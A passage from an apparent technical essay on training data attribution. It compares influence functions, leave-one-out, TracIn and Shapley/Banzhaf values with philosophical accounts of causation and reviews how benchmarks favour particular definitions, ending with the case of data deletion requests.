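The influence function can closely match leave-one-out for single examples and still misestimate the effect of deleting a group. In the penalised example, it gives half the true effect of deleting B. If we repeat every example 1,000 times and keep the same average loss and penalty, the estimate for deleting one copy of B is wrong by only one part in 2,000. But that deletion changes the prediction by just 0.00025, and the estimate for deleting all 1,000 copies is still half the true value.

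## Dependence, production and responsibility: the same dispute in philosophy

Philosophers have long argued about cases like the three copies of A, with rocks, votes and poisons in place of training examples. They ask what makes one event a cause of another when a backup would have produced the same effect. Their theories are only analogous to the definitions of influence, and each analogy is imperfect.

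### Counterfactual dependence

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, builds on David Hume's remark that, without the cause, the effect "never had existed". For Lewis, an event e depends causally on an event c if both happened and e would not have happened without c. To judge this, he considers the possible worlds without c that are most similar to the actual one. If e doesn't happen in those worlds either, it depends on c.

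Leave-one-out influence applies much the same test to a training example as Lewis applies to a cause. The most similar world without the example is presumably a rerun with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, since Lewis gives special weight to exact matches over large regions of space and time. His account therefore fits an example's influence on one model better than its expected influence across training runs.

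It also explains why the other copies stay in the dataset. Suppose all three copies came from one web page. In the most similar world without A1, the page and the other two copies still exist, and only the collection of A1 failed. Lewis rejects reasoning from an effect back to its cause, so we can't infer from A1's absence that the page never existed and that A2 and A3 would be missing too. Measuring the page's contribution requires the group influence of all three copies.

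Dependence either holds or doesn't, whereas leave-one-out influence has a size and a sign.

### Overdetermination and pre-emption

An event can cause an effect that does not depend on it. In overdetermination, several sufficient causes act together, as when two rocks hit a bottle at the same moment and either alone would have broken it. In pre-emption, one cause acts before a backup can. *Two Concepts of Causation* (Hall, 2004) describes Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Her throw was clearly a cause and Billy's was not, even though his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

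The copies of A fit either description, depending on how training uses them. When every step uses all four examples, the copies together raise w₁ and overdetermine its final value of 1. In the one-pass run with a step size of 1, A1 pre-empts A2 and A3 by raising w₁ from 0 to 1, after which they don't change it. Leave-one-out influence is zero for every copy in both runs.

Lewis set symmetrical overdetermination aside because he had no "firm naive opinions" about it. For pre-emption, he proposed that c is a cause of e if a chain of dependence leads from c to e, even when e does not depend on c directly. Suppose Billy puts his rock down when he sees Suzy throw. From then on, the shattering depends on the flight of her rock, and the flight depends on her throw, so her throw counts as a cause of the shattering.

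The proposal fails if both rocks are in the air, because the shattering then doesn't depend on any part of the flight of Suzy's rock. It fails for A1 for the same reason. The value of w₁ after the first step depends on A1, but the final value doesn't depend on that earlier value, because the step on A2 would bring w₁ to 1 from any starting point. A1 drops out of the SGD-influence calculation at this same step, where the change A1 made to w₁ is multiplied by zero.

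We could describe the outcome more precisely by saying that w₁ reached 1 at the first step instead of the second. Hall thinks this strategy fails in general. He imagines a Smart Rock that would break the bottle at exactly the same time and in the same way if Suzy's rock went off course. A2 is such a backup for the finished model, since the final weights are identical with or without A1.

Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, later accepted that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. In his revised theory, as Hall describes it, c is a cause of e if altering c in various ways would have altered e correspondingly. This resembles an influence function, but an influence function alters only an example's weight, while Lewis's test also allows changes to its desired output. In the one-pass run, changing the desired output of A1 or A2 has no effect on the finished model, while changing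 A3's alters w₁ to match, because A3 is the last copy used. The test therefore picks out A3, even though A3 did not change the model in the actual run. Hall's objection that noncauses can easily affect how an event happens applies here too.

### Production

Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, in Lewis's simple sense. The other is production, which holds when one event helps to bring another about. Production is transitive, so if c produces d and d produces e, then c produces e. It runs through an unbroken series of intermediate events. Whether c produces e is determined only by the process connecting them, so an unused backup cause makes no difference.

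Hall's speculative analysis of production starts with simple situations in which, at each moment, exactly one minimal set of events is sufficient for the effect. Given some further conditions, the members of these sets produce the effect. In a messier situation, a process also counts as production if it matches a process in one of the simple situations, or is a chain of processes that do. If we remove A2 and A3 from the one-pass run, the step on A1 takes w₁ from 0 to 1. The first step of the actual run matches this, so A1 is a producer. The step on A2 would also take w₁ from 0 to 1 if A2 were the only copy, but in the actual run it started from 1 and changed nothing, so it does not match.

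Ideal TracIn agrees, giving 1 to A1 and 0 to the other copies, and backups don't affect its scores either. But TracIn departs from production in three ways:

- **It does not pass credit along a chain.** In the model whose output is the product of three weights, the output stays at 0 until the third weight moves, so the first two examples score zero. All three examples helped to produce the output.
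- **It counts effects that later training erased.** The early example E scored 5, but the step on the later example L would have brought the prediction to 1 with or without E, so E did not help to produce the final prediction.
- **Its checkpoint version scores examples that training never used.** A training step that never happened cannot produce anything.

Dependence can also occur without production. In another of Hall's stories, Suzy flies a bomber while Billy, far away, shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have attacked her. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, although no physical process connects the shot to her plane. Hall calls this double prevention because Billy prevents something that would have prevented the bombing.

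A training run can have the same structure. Suppose training starts from weights of zero and takes one step of size 1 on each of three new examples, in the order shown. The query is (1, 0), so the model's prediction for it is w₁.

| Example | Input | Desired output | Weights after the step | TracIn | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.75 |
| V | (0, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.25 |
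| Z | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

V never changes w₁, so TracIn gives it a score of zero even though it affects the prediction. After the step on V, the model already predicts 0 for Z, so Z has no gradient. Without V, the model would predict 0.5 for Z, and correcting that error would lower w₁ to 0.75. V protects the prediction from Z as Billy protects Suzy.

### Necessary members of sufficient sets

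Overdetermination is a practical problem in law, where two polluters might each escape liability by pointing to the other. The NESS test avoids this by defining a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated the idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright developed it in 1985. According to Fumerton and Kress's *Causation and the Law* (2001), most scholars consider Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's.

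In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. No single walker was necessary or sufficient for the rescue, but each was a necessary member of a pair that was sufficient, so all three were causes.

Each copy of A also passes the test for the event "w₁ reaches 1", because each is sufficient alone. More generally, if adding data can bring about an outcome but never undo it, an example passes the test exactly when adding it to at least one subset of the data changes the outcome. This is also exactly when its Shapley and Banzhaf values are above zero.

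The match no longer holds when some data can undo the effect of other data. Braham and van Hees call a set of actions sufficient only if it guarantees the outcome no matter what everyone else does. Training on E alone gives a prediction of 5, but E is not sufficient for that prediction because adding L can reverse it. The Shapley value still includes the 5 in its average.

Pre-emption is also difficult for the NESS test. A2 alone would have been sufficient for w₁ to reach 1, so a simple reading of the test counts A2 as a cause in the one-pass run, although the step on A2 changed nothing. A defender of the test can require that the process leading from the cause to the effect actually took place. In *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, Wright ties causation to the laws of nature and their "instantiation in specific situations", which suggests such a requirement.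 Shapley and Banzhaf values can't reflect whether the process took place, because they use only the results of finished training runs.

### Degrees of responsibility and voting power

The NESS test says only whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility,

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make the outcome depend on the cause. Something that is not a cause has responsibility 0. If a candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any other vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has responsibility 1.

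The event "w₁ reaches 1" depends on A1 only after we remove A2 and A3, so k is 2 and A1's responsibility is 1/3. This equals its Shapley value and exceeds its Banzhaf value of 1/4. Responsibility and the Shapley value differ in other cases. In the 11–0 election, a voter's Shapley value is 1/11 and the Banzhaf value is about 0.25. Three jointly necessary examples each have responsibility 1 but a Shapley value of 1/3. Responsibility depends only on the smallest change that makes an example decisive, while the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over all subsets.

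Braham and van Hees start from the actions people actually took. They count the sets of these actions in which a given action is pivotal, meaning that the set is sufficient for the outcome with the action but not without it. They then divide each count by the total for all participants, so the shares add up to 1. These shares are closely related to the normalised Banzhaf index, which measures voting power. The Banzhaf value for data uses a similar count, with examples as voters and subsets of the data as coalitions.

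These measures of responsibility and causal share require an event that either happens or doesn't, so applying them to a prediction means choosing a threshold. Each cell in the next table gives the score of one copy of A, then the score of B. For the Shapley and Banzhaf columns, v is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise.

| Event | Chockler and Halpern | Braham and van Hees | Shapley | Banzhaf |
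|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ reaches 1 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/4, 0 |
| Prediction reaches 1 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/8, 1/8 |
| Prediction reaches 2 | 1/3, 1 | 1/10, 7/10 | 1/12, 3/4 | 1/8, 7/8 |

B is either no more important than a copy of A or several times as important, depending on the threshold. Shapley and Banzhaf values can avoid this dependence on the threshold if v is the prediction itself, because the size of each change then counts.

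Responsibility also depends on how much of the process the causal model includes. Chockler and Halpern compare two models of the broken bottle. If the model includes only the throws and the shattering, both Suzy and Billy are causes. If it also includes whether each rock hit the bottle, Billy is not a cause, because his rock did not hit.

Similarly, we can include in the description of the one-pass run whether each step moved w₁. A2 and A3 then have responsibility 0. A1's responsibility is 1 if we hold fixed that the later steps moved nothing. It is 1/3 if we reject as unreasonable a scenario in which A1 is absent and the later steps still move nothing, since the step on A2 would then have moved w₁. The same formula can therefore give the copies 1/3 each, like the Shapley value, or 1, 0 and 0, like ideal TracIn.

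Chockler and Halpern define blame as an agent's expected responsibility, given what the agent knew before acting. If ten marksmen fire and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but none of them knows which, the marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and each of the ten has blame 1/10. Similarly, an attacker who plants A1 without knowing the training order faces a one-third chance that A1 is the first copy used. If being first gives A1 responsibility 1, the attacker's blame is 1/3, which equals A1's average TracIn score over all orders.

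### Is sharing credit a causal claim?

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?* that causation does not come in degrees, although responsibility and causal shares both seem to treat it as if it does. In their example, one co-author had the main idea, another spent the most hours on routine work, and a third wrote most of the words. Each contribution matters for some purpose, but they see no further fact about who caused the paper to the greatest degree. Decisions can rely directly on whatever a theory uses to define degrees of causation, such as how close an action came to being necessary.

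Philosophers also distinguish how much of an effect someone caused from how much of a cause someone was. If one person's waste adds more pollution to a lake than another's, that person caused more of the pollution. In this sense, B caused 1 of the prediction of 2, and the copies of A together caused the other 1. But when the copies act together in every step, comparing finished models does not reveal an amount that A1 alone caused. We get 1/3 for A1 only by dividing the joint effect among the copies.

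Braham and van Hees regard their shares as empirical because they count sets of actions that people actually performed. The counting still involves a choice, as one of their examples shows. A five-member committee adopts a proposal if member 1 supports it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote in favour. Counting only minimal sets, those with no superfluous members, gives member 1 a share of 1/13 and each of the others 3/13. Counting every set in which a member is pivotal raises member 1's share to 11/23 and lowers each of the others' to 3/23. Braham and van Hees prefer the second result because member 1 can achieve alone what the others can achieve only together. That is a sensible reason, but the votes and the voting rule are the same under both counts, so those facts alone don't determine the shares.

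Shapley and Banzhaf values also combine causal facts with a rule for weighting them. The result of training on each subset is a causal fact that can be checked by retraining, but the weights on those results are not causal facts. For the Shapley value, the weights follow from the requirement that scores add up to the total, which is a rule for dividing that total among examples. The null-player axiom is closer to a causal principle, since it gives no credit to examples that never make a difference.

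In another example from Braham and van Hees, three firms each dump enough poison to kill all the fish in a river, and each has a share of 1/3. One firm then buys another and continues both lots of dumping. The simple count now gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, but Braham and van Hees think the shares should be 2/3 and 1/3, so they revise their method to count separate acts. The same choice between counting suppliers and counting acts arises when one person supplies two copies of A and another supplies one. Counting acts seems reasonable for polluters, because each dumping is a further wrong, but less reasonable for data suppliers, who can easily copy a file. The pattern of causes is the same in both cases, so if we want different shares, the reason must be fairness.

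The law already separates these questions. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, distinguishes natural causation, legal responsibility and ultimate liability. Chockler and Halpern give an example from American tort law. If Suzy and Billy together break Ned's $100 bottle and Billy cannot pay, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, even though she was not the only cause. Similarly, two people can fully agree on the effect of each training example and still disagree about how to divide royalties.

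### One causal relation or several?

Hall argues for pluralism on the grounds that dependence and production obey incompatible principles. If dependence were always enough for production, Billy's shot would have produced the bombing even though no continuous process connected the two. Since both sets of principles seem true, Hall infers that they describe different relations.

He adds that the two relations have different uses. Suppose a player cares only about his team winning, and the team will certainly win without him but probably lose if he plays. His decision should follow dependence, so he should stay on the bench, even though he could help produce a win only by playing. But an electron persists from one moment to the next only if its earlier stage helps to produce its later one, and dependence alone is not enough. By analogy, a pluralist can accept both A1's leave-one-out influence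 of 0 and its TracIn score of 1 in the one-pass run.

Monists reply that one causal notion is basic. Wright argues that all causal language rests on a single core sense, which the NESS test captures. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes a single kind of causal "stuff" that people describe at two levels. Beckers, in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, combines the NESS test with a requirement that the cause make a difference.

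A monist could also keep production and deny that dependence is causation. Hall concedes that production seems more central, since people readily call Suzy's throw a cause but hesitate to call Billy's shot one. He keeps dependence because decisions and explanations rely on it, and because he sees no other way for an absence to be a cause. Kistler (2025) finds in *Metaphysics of Causation* that none of the main theories gives a complete analysis of causation, though some help distinguish several useful causal concepts.

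The one-pass run offers some support for pluralism. The copies of A are interchangeable in every comparison of finished models, so no scoring method that uses only those comparisons and treats interchangeable examples alike can score them 1, 0 and 0. Those comparisons leave out information about what happened during training.

But a monist can describe that information as dependence too. If training had skipped the step on A1, the prediction right after that step would have been 0 instead of 1. So each term of ideal TracIn also measures dependence, but of the model's next state instead of its final one. This reply works well for training runs, because we can repeat any step with and without an example. Even if dependence is the only causal relation, though, we still have to specify which outcome, at which moment, an attribution score should explain.

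## How far the scores agree in experiments, and what benchmarks reward

We chose the small datasets in the earlier sections to make the definitions disagree, and they might agree more on real data. Evidence from real data is harder to interpret, because computing exact scores for a neural network takes so much retraining that most experiments compare estimators, which add their own errors.

### Twelve methods on the same language models

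Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve ways of scoring training documents, which they sorted into four families:

- **Gradients:** plain gradient products, products of gradients scaled to equal length, a version adjusted for the Adam optimiser, and an influence function with an approximate Hessian.
- **Internal states:** similarity between the model's final-layer states (at the last token or averaged over all tokens) or between its attention patterns.
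- **Embeddings:** similarity according to either of two separate text-embedding models.
- **Word overlap:** three measures of shared vocabulary, including BM25, a standard formula in search engines.

Only the gradient methods derive from a definition of influence. The others assume that a training document influenced an output if the two are similar.

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. They compared the methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

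Methods mostly clustered by family, and the clusters changed little between models and tasks. Gradient-based and embedding-based scores had negligible rank correlation. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing is right half the time. The only pairs of methods with accuracy consistently above 0.75 came from the same family, and the only cross-family pair to exceed 0.65 was word overlap with embeddings. Not all pairs within a family did this well, since Adam-adjusted gradients and the influence function reached only 0.56 on general instructions.

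Gradient products and Hessian-adjusted scores had negligible rank correlation, yet they predicted each other's pairwise choices well. These results seem contradictory because a ranking consists of pairwise choices, so the explanation must lie in how the test works. Schoenegger and Roth instead take the results to mean that two methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the whole ranking.

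For each query, the test draws 2,000 random pairs of documents and uses 80 per cent of them to fit a single weight. It then predicts the other method's choices on the remaining pairs from the sign of

weight × (score of one document − score of the other).

If the weight is negative, as it may be, the test predicts the opposite order, so a perfectly reversed ranking is perfectly predictable. Kendall's τ, another measure of rank correlation, is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. The test's accuracy is therefore about (1 + |τ|)/2, and an accuracy of 0.75 corresponds to a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5. If two methods rank the documents identically for one query and in exactly opposite orders for another, their average correlation is 0 and their predictability is 100 per cent. High predictability with almost no average correlation suggests a similar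 mixture of agreement and reversal.

A score that takes less compute but reverses on some queries is a useful substitute only if we know which queries those are. Finding out means computing the more compute-intensive score for at least a few documents per query. The cross-family results support substitution even less, since an accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a |τ| of only 0.3.

Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 sets of nearest neighbours to see what the methods were matching. BM25 often matched repeated prompt templates. Gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped safety refusals with unrelated examples that teach the model its knowledge cut-off date, presumably because neither kind involves solving a task.

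The study included no method based on retraining, which would have taken too much computation. Its results therefore can't show which ranking is closest to the effect of removing data, or whether leave-one-out influence agrees with the Shapley value.

### An earlier comparison on BERT

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had already found only a modest correlation between gradient-based and similarity-based scores. They tested BERT, an earlier language model, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews and the logical relation between two sentences. Unlike in the 2026 study, using the Hessian barely changed the order of the training examples. The two studies differ in their models, the parameters they score and how they approximate the Hessian, and neither isolates which difference matters.

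Pezeshkpour and colleagues then removed the 500 highest-scoring training examples for each of 50 test inputs, retrained, and recorded the average change in the probability of the original prediction.

| Examples removed | Sentiment | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Most similar (Euclidean distance) | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| Highest gradient product | −0.52 | −0.45 |
| Highest influence-function score | −0.53 | −0.41 |

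On sentiment, similarity did as well as the gradient methods despite ranking the examples differently. That can happen because the test measures the joint effect of 500 examples rather than their order, and several different groups may be able to support the same prediction. Similarity was also much faster. The team estimated 0.2 seconds for the 1,821 sentiment test sentences, compared with six days for an influence function covering the top five layers.

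### Leave-one-out against Shapley

The earlier paper *Scalability vs. Utility* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) compares definitions that do involve retraining and proves two kinds of result in favour of the Shapley value.

Wu and colleagues compare the Shapley value with leave-one-out influence for a nearest-neighbour classifier, in which the K training examples closest to the query vote. They call a score order-preserving for two examples if the one with the higher score is also expected to help more when added to a random dataset. They prove that the Shapley value preserves the order of every pair with different scores, provided that a random new example always has some chance of being farther from the query than any given training example. Leave-one-out influence preserves the order only when both examples are among the K nearest. Deleting an example outside the K nearest never changes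 the vote, so its leave-one-out influence is zero. In a random dataset, however, some of the nearer examples may be missing, so the example may get to vote.

The theorem is informative for someone who will reuse the examples in other datasets. But it is close to circular as an argument that the Shapley value is better in general, because the criterion concerns other datasets, which leave-one-out influence was never meant to describe.

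The other results concern how far scores can spread out. Suppose that removing one example from any training set of size N changes the loss on any query by at most C/N. Then two leave-one-out scores can differ by at most C/(N − 1), while two Shapley values can differ by at most

C × (1 + ln(N − 1)) / (N − 1).

With 1,001 examples, the second limit is about eight times the first. Wu and colleagues derive a similar result for differentially private training, which restricts the effect of any one example. There the limit for Shapley values is the average of the limits at all smaller training-set sizes, so it is higher if the privacy guarantee weakens on small datasets, as it typically does. Because both results are upper limits, they show that Shapley values could separate good examples from bad more widely, not that they do.

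The experiments are more persuasive. In one, the team scored 1,000 handwritten digits from one collection by how much they helped a classifier on digits from a second collection, then retrained it on only those with positive scores. The table gives the accuracy on the second collection in per cent.

| Filter | Trained on MNIST, tested on USPS | Trained on USPS, tested on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.70 | 23.35 |
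| Leave-one-out | 29.40 | 23.53 |
| Shapley, sampled orders | 44.90 | 29.55 |
| Leave-one-out, nearest-neighbour | 37.40 | 24.50 |
| Shapley, nearest-neighbour | 47.00 | 29.80 |

Part of the gap may come from the filter, which keeps only examples with positive scores. Accuracy on 1,000 images changes in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so deleting one example will often leave it unchanged. That example then scores zero, and the filter removes it. Shapley scores also did better at finding wrong labels and at choosing a small representative dataset.

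It is less clear that the Shapley-style scores did better because they were Shapley values. The nearest-neighbour version was usually the best or close to it. But in a separate test on a neural network, its rank correlation with a careful estimate of the network's own Shapley values was only 0.08, so a score can evidently be useful without accurately estimating Shapley values.

In *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) later tested whether an example's score keeps the same sign when the rest of the training data changes. They placed each of 50 training examples in five random training sets for BERT and counted how many examples had scores that changed sign at least once. The table gives the percentages for the smallest and largest training sets in their main comparison.

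| Task | Leave-one-out, 500 examples | Shapley, 500 | Leave-one-out, 2,000 | Shapley, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 86 | 30 | 90 | 46 |
| Film reviews (MR) | 98 | 18 | 100 | 44 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 96 | 28 | 90 | 48 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 86 | 56 | 78 | 66 |

If signs were random, about 94 per cent of examples would change sign at least once, so most of the leave-one-out figures are what we would expect from noise. Shapley values were more stable in every setting except SST-2 with 1,000 examples, where 50 per cent of examples changed sign, against 38 per cent for leave-one-out. Their advantage was smaller on the larger training sets. Wang, Lin and colleagues also calculated the two scores differently, computing leave-one-out influence exactly but approximating the Shapley value by replacing fine-tuning with a simpler regression, which has no training noise of its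 own.

Their theoretical argument bounds the chance of a wrong sign by the variance of a score divided by the square of its mean. The bound is no higher for the Shapley value than for leave-one-out if average contributions shrink as the training set grows and if their variance is at least as high on the full dataset as on average across all sizes. Both assumptions are plausible for typical data, but they fail for examples that are useful only together, whose contributions grow with the training set.

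A much smaller comparison shows how a rank correlation can mislead. *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)* (2026) scores five datasets that a buyer might acquire. The same dataset scores highest under exact Shapley values (0.0028) and leave-one-out influence (0.0027). Under each definition, the other four scores are statistically indistinguishable from zero, so their order is noise, and a correlation computed over all five would mostly measure that noise. The same can happen with 50,000 examples if only a few hundred matter.

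Rankings can also vary widely under a single definition. In *Data Shapley* (2019), Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for the same medical centres' data with different kinds of model. The rank correlation between the values for logistic regression and for a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 0.32 and ranged from −0.17 to 0.53. A correlation of 0.3 between two definitions would therefore be within the range that one definition can produce when the model changes.

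### Correlation with leave-one-out retraining

Direct comparisons of definitions are rare, so researchers usually judge methods by a benchmark. In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran three common tests on nine methods that need little retraining, a criterion that excluded Shapley and Banzhaf values.

The most direct test is to delete examples one at a time, retrain the model each time, and correlate the actual changes with the predicted ones. For a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, every method did better than chance, and most versions of the influence function did very well. For a small neural network on the same digits, no method did well. Retraining noise may explain part of the failure.

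This test favours leave-one-out influence by construction. The next table shows how strongly, using the version of the four-example dataset in which the desired output is 3 for the copies of A and 0.9 for B. It lists the results for each definition's exact values on this test and on the linear datamodeling score, which the next subsection explains.

| Definition | Each copy of A | B | Correlation with leave-one-out | Linear datamodeling score |
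|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| TracIn, all examples in every step | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | −1 |
| TracIn, one pass | 3, 0, 0 | 0.9 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

Exact Shapley values get the lowest possible correlation. Banzhaf values get the highest, even though they give each copy 0.75 where leave-one-out gives 0, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. Influence functions give every example zero, so their correlation is undefined.

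### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests groups of training examples instead of single deletions. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* describes it as the standard measure. The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually half its size.
2. Train one or more models on each subset and average their outputs for the query.
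3. Predict each output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, and average it over queries.

Removing half the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, so the effect is easier to detect. On a larger image classifier, a music model and a small language model, Deng, Li and colleagues found that only TRAK had a clearly positive LDS. TRAK approximates the network by a linear model of its gradients and averages over many trained networks.

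The LDS also favors a particular definition, which depends on the subset size. If every subset leaves out exactly one example, the predicted output is a constant minus that example's score, and the actual output is a constant minus its leave-one-out influence, so the LDS is the rank correlation between the scores and leave-one-out influence. When the subsets contain half the data, the Banzhaf value should score highest, because Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear fit to the model's outputs on random subsets of about that size.

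In the table above, the half-size subsets contain two examples, so each includes at least one copy of A. The copies together always contribute 3, and only the presence of B changes the output. If the subsets contained one example instead, the output would be 3 for a copy of A and 0.9 for B. The Shapley value would get an LDS of 1, while leave-one-out and Banzhaf would get −1. Choosing the benchmark's subset size is the same kind of decision as choosing the weights of a semivalue.

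Because the LDS adds up individual scores, it also favors methods that score each training example separately. Heidari and colleagues point out that different patterns of interaction can produce identical individual scores, so the LDS cannot distinguish between those patterns. A method that models interactions has to discard them before the LDS can be applied.

Training noise lowers the result further. If λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets, then averaging R runs per subset gives, for the ordinary correlation,

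measured score = true score / √(1 + λ/R).

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation* reports a median λ of 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. With the usual five runs, a method that predicted the average outputs perfectly would score about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on the BERT task. Differences in a method's LDS across datasets can therefore reflect the noise more than the method. Comparisons between methods on the same query are safer, because noise shrinks all their scores by the same factor. Estimating λ and correcting for it reproduced the five-run results with two to five times fewer retrainings.

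### Finding mislabelled examples

In the remaining test, researchers change some training labels, train a model, and check whether an attribution method ranks the altered examples near the top of a list for human inspection. They don't need to retrain the model to establish the right answer, because they know which labels they changed.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, Garima and colleagues gave each mislabelled image the wrong label that a correctly trained model scored highest. They ranked the images by self-influence, expecting the mislabelled ones to score highly because little else in the data supports their labels. The first 20 per cent of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images. The same portion contained less than 50 per cent when the ranking came from influence functions or from representer points, a method that splits a prediction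 into contributions from the training examples. Correcting the labels identified with TracIn also improved test accuracy more than correcting those identified with the other two methods.

All three methods used only the network's last layer, so the comparison was even in that respect. However, TracIn used checkpoints from throughout training, while influence functions used only the final model. That model fitted 99.6 per cent of the training data, including wrong labels, and its gradients on the mislabelled images had mostly vanished. The result is good evidence that earlier checkpoints help to find bad labels, but much weaker evidence that TracIn measures the influence of one example on another more accurately.

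This is because TracIn's self-influence is the sum over checkpoints of

step size × (length of the example's gradient)².

A high score therefore means that the example was hard to fit, which is a sensible warning sign for a bad label, but the score involves no query other than the example itself. Deng, Li and colleagues note that dividing each gradient product by the lengths of both gradients makes every example's self-influence exactly 1, so the method can do no better than chance on this test. Yet the same normalised score worked well in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' removal experiments.

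Studies of the Shapley value usually run the test differently, by ranking examples by how little they contribute to accuracy on correctly labelled data. Kwon and Zou's results showed that this version favours definitions that give weight to small training sets. Wang, Lin and colleagues give this as the likely reason why they found wrong labels faster with their Shapley estimates in seven of eight experiments. Wang and Jia cite earlier results of this kind as a sign that leave-one-out influence is worse at telling good data from bad. It probably is, but it is defined as the effect of deleting an example rather than as a measure of data quality.

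### Can a test be neutral?

Each of these tests takes its correct answer from a particular comparison: deleting one example, training on a random half of the data, or changing a label. A score designed to measure something else does worse on the test, even if it is computed exactly. In the mislabelling test, everyone agrees on which labels were changed, but this doesn't establish how much any example influenced a prediction.

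One option is to test each estimator only against the quantity it is meant to estimate, as Bae and colleagues did when they compared influence functions with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). This allows a fair comparison between estimators of the same quantity, but it doesn't help us choose between quantities.

Another approach is to run many tests and prefer a method that wins them all. TRAK comes close in Deng, Li and colleagues' benchmark, but influence functions match or beat it on the linear classifier, so the winner depends on the model. Doing well on every test would be good evidence that a method is robust, but not that it uses the right definition of influence.

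Researchers often mix the targets. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library, states that Shapley values could in principle solve data attribution exactly. The library's methods instead approximate leave-one-out effects, assume that these effects are additive, and use the LDS for validation. These are reasonable engineering choices, but a high LDS for such a method is not evidence that it approximates the Shapley value.

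### Judging attribution by pretraining decisions

In their November 2026 position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues propose to stop looking for the correct influence score and ask whether attribution helps developers choose better data for pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. They argue that the useful product is a property that explains why some documents helped, since a ranking of documents applies only to the training run it came from. Developers could use that property to select new data without computing influence again.

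Matlin and colleagues propose testing such a rule against ways of selecting data that need less computation, such as a quality classifier or a filter based on how well a small model predicts each text. The test would use a new body of text and give every approach the same total computing budget, which must also cover discovering the rule. They accept that their position fails if rules derived from attribution do not win. They report no experiments.

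Matlin and colleagues illustrate the idea with work by Coalson and colleagues (2025) on toxic text. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10 per cent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and a few unusual tokens in harmless text. After separating these and penalising about 2 per cent of tokens during pretraining, Coalson and colleagues cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Matlin and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that this beats a toxicity classifier that needs little computation, once the computation used to calculate influence is included.

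The proposal has an advantage over the usual benchmarks because it tests a decision that someone would actually make and counts the cost. Like them, it is not neutral, because it measures the value of changing the data at a particular point in training, given the current mixture and the remaining budget. In the four-example dataset, a fully trained model gains nothing from another copy of A or B, although those examples account for its whole prediction. Matlin and colleagues say that data which formed an ability may have no further value, so their test is the wrong one for a writer seeking payment for past use of her work.

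Failure would also be hard to interpret. A rule might underperform because the property it relies on does not matter, or because the influence scores behind it were inaccurate. Matlin and colleagues suggest distinguishing these causes by checking the scores against retraining on small models. That check again requires deciding how much data to remove and what to compare the result with.

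## Choosing a definition for a given purpose

Every benchmark assumes a definition of influence, so users must choose a definition based on what they will do with the scores. Answering a deletion request to a company requires a different comparison from dividing royalties in a market, even for the same training example.

### Deleting data on request

When a person asks a company to remove her records, the company wants to know how its model will behave without them. The definition that fits this purpose is the group influence of all the requested records, measured by retraining from scratch on the remaining data. Adding up separate leave-one-out scores can't replace this measurement, since the scores for the three copies of A add up to zero.

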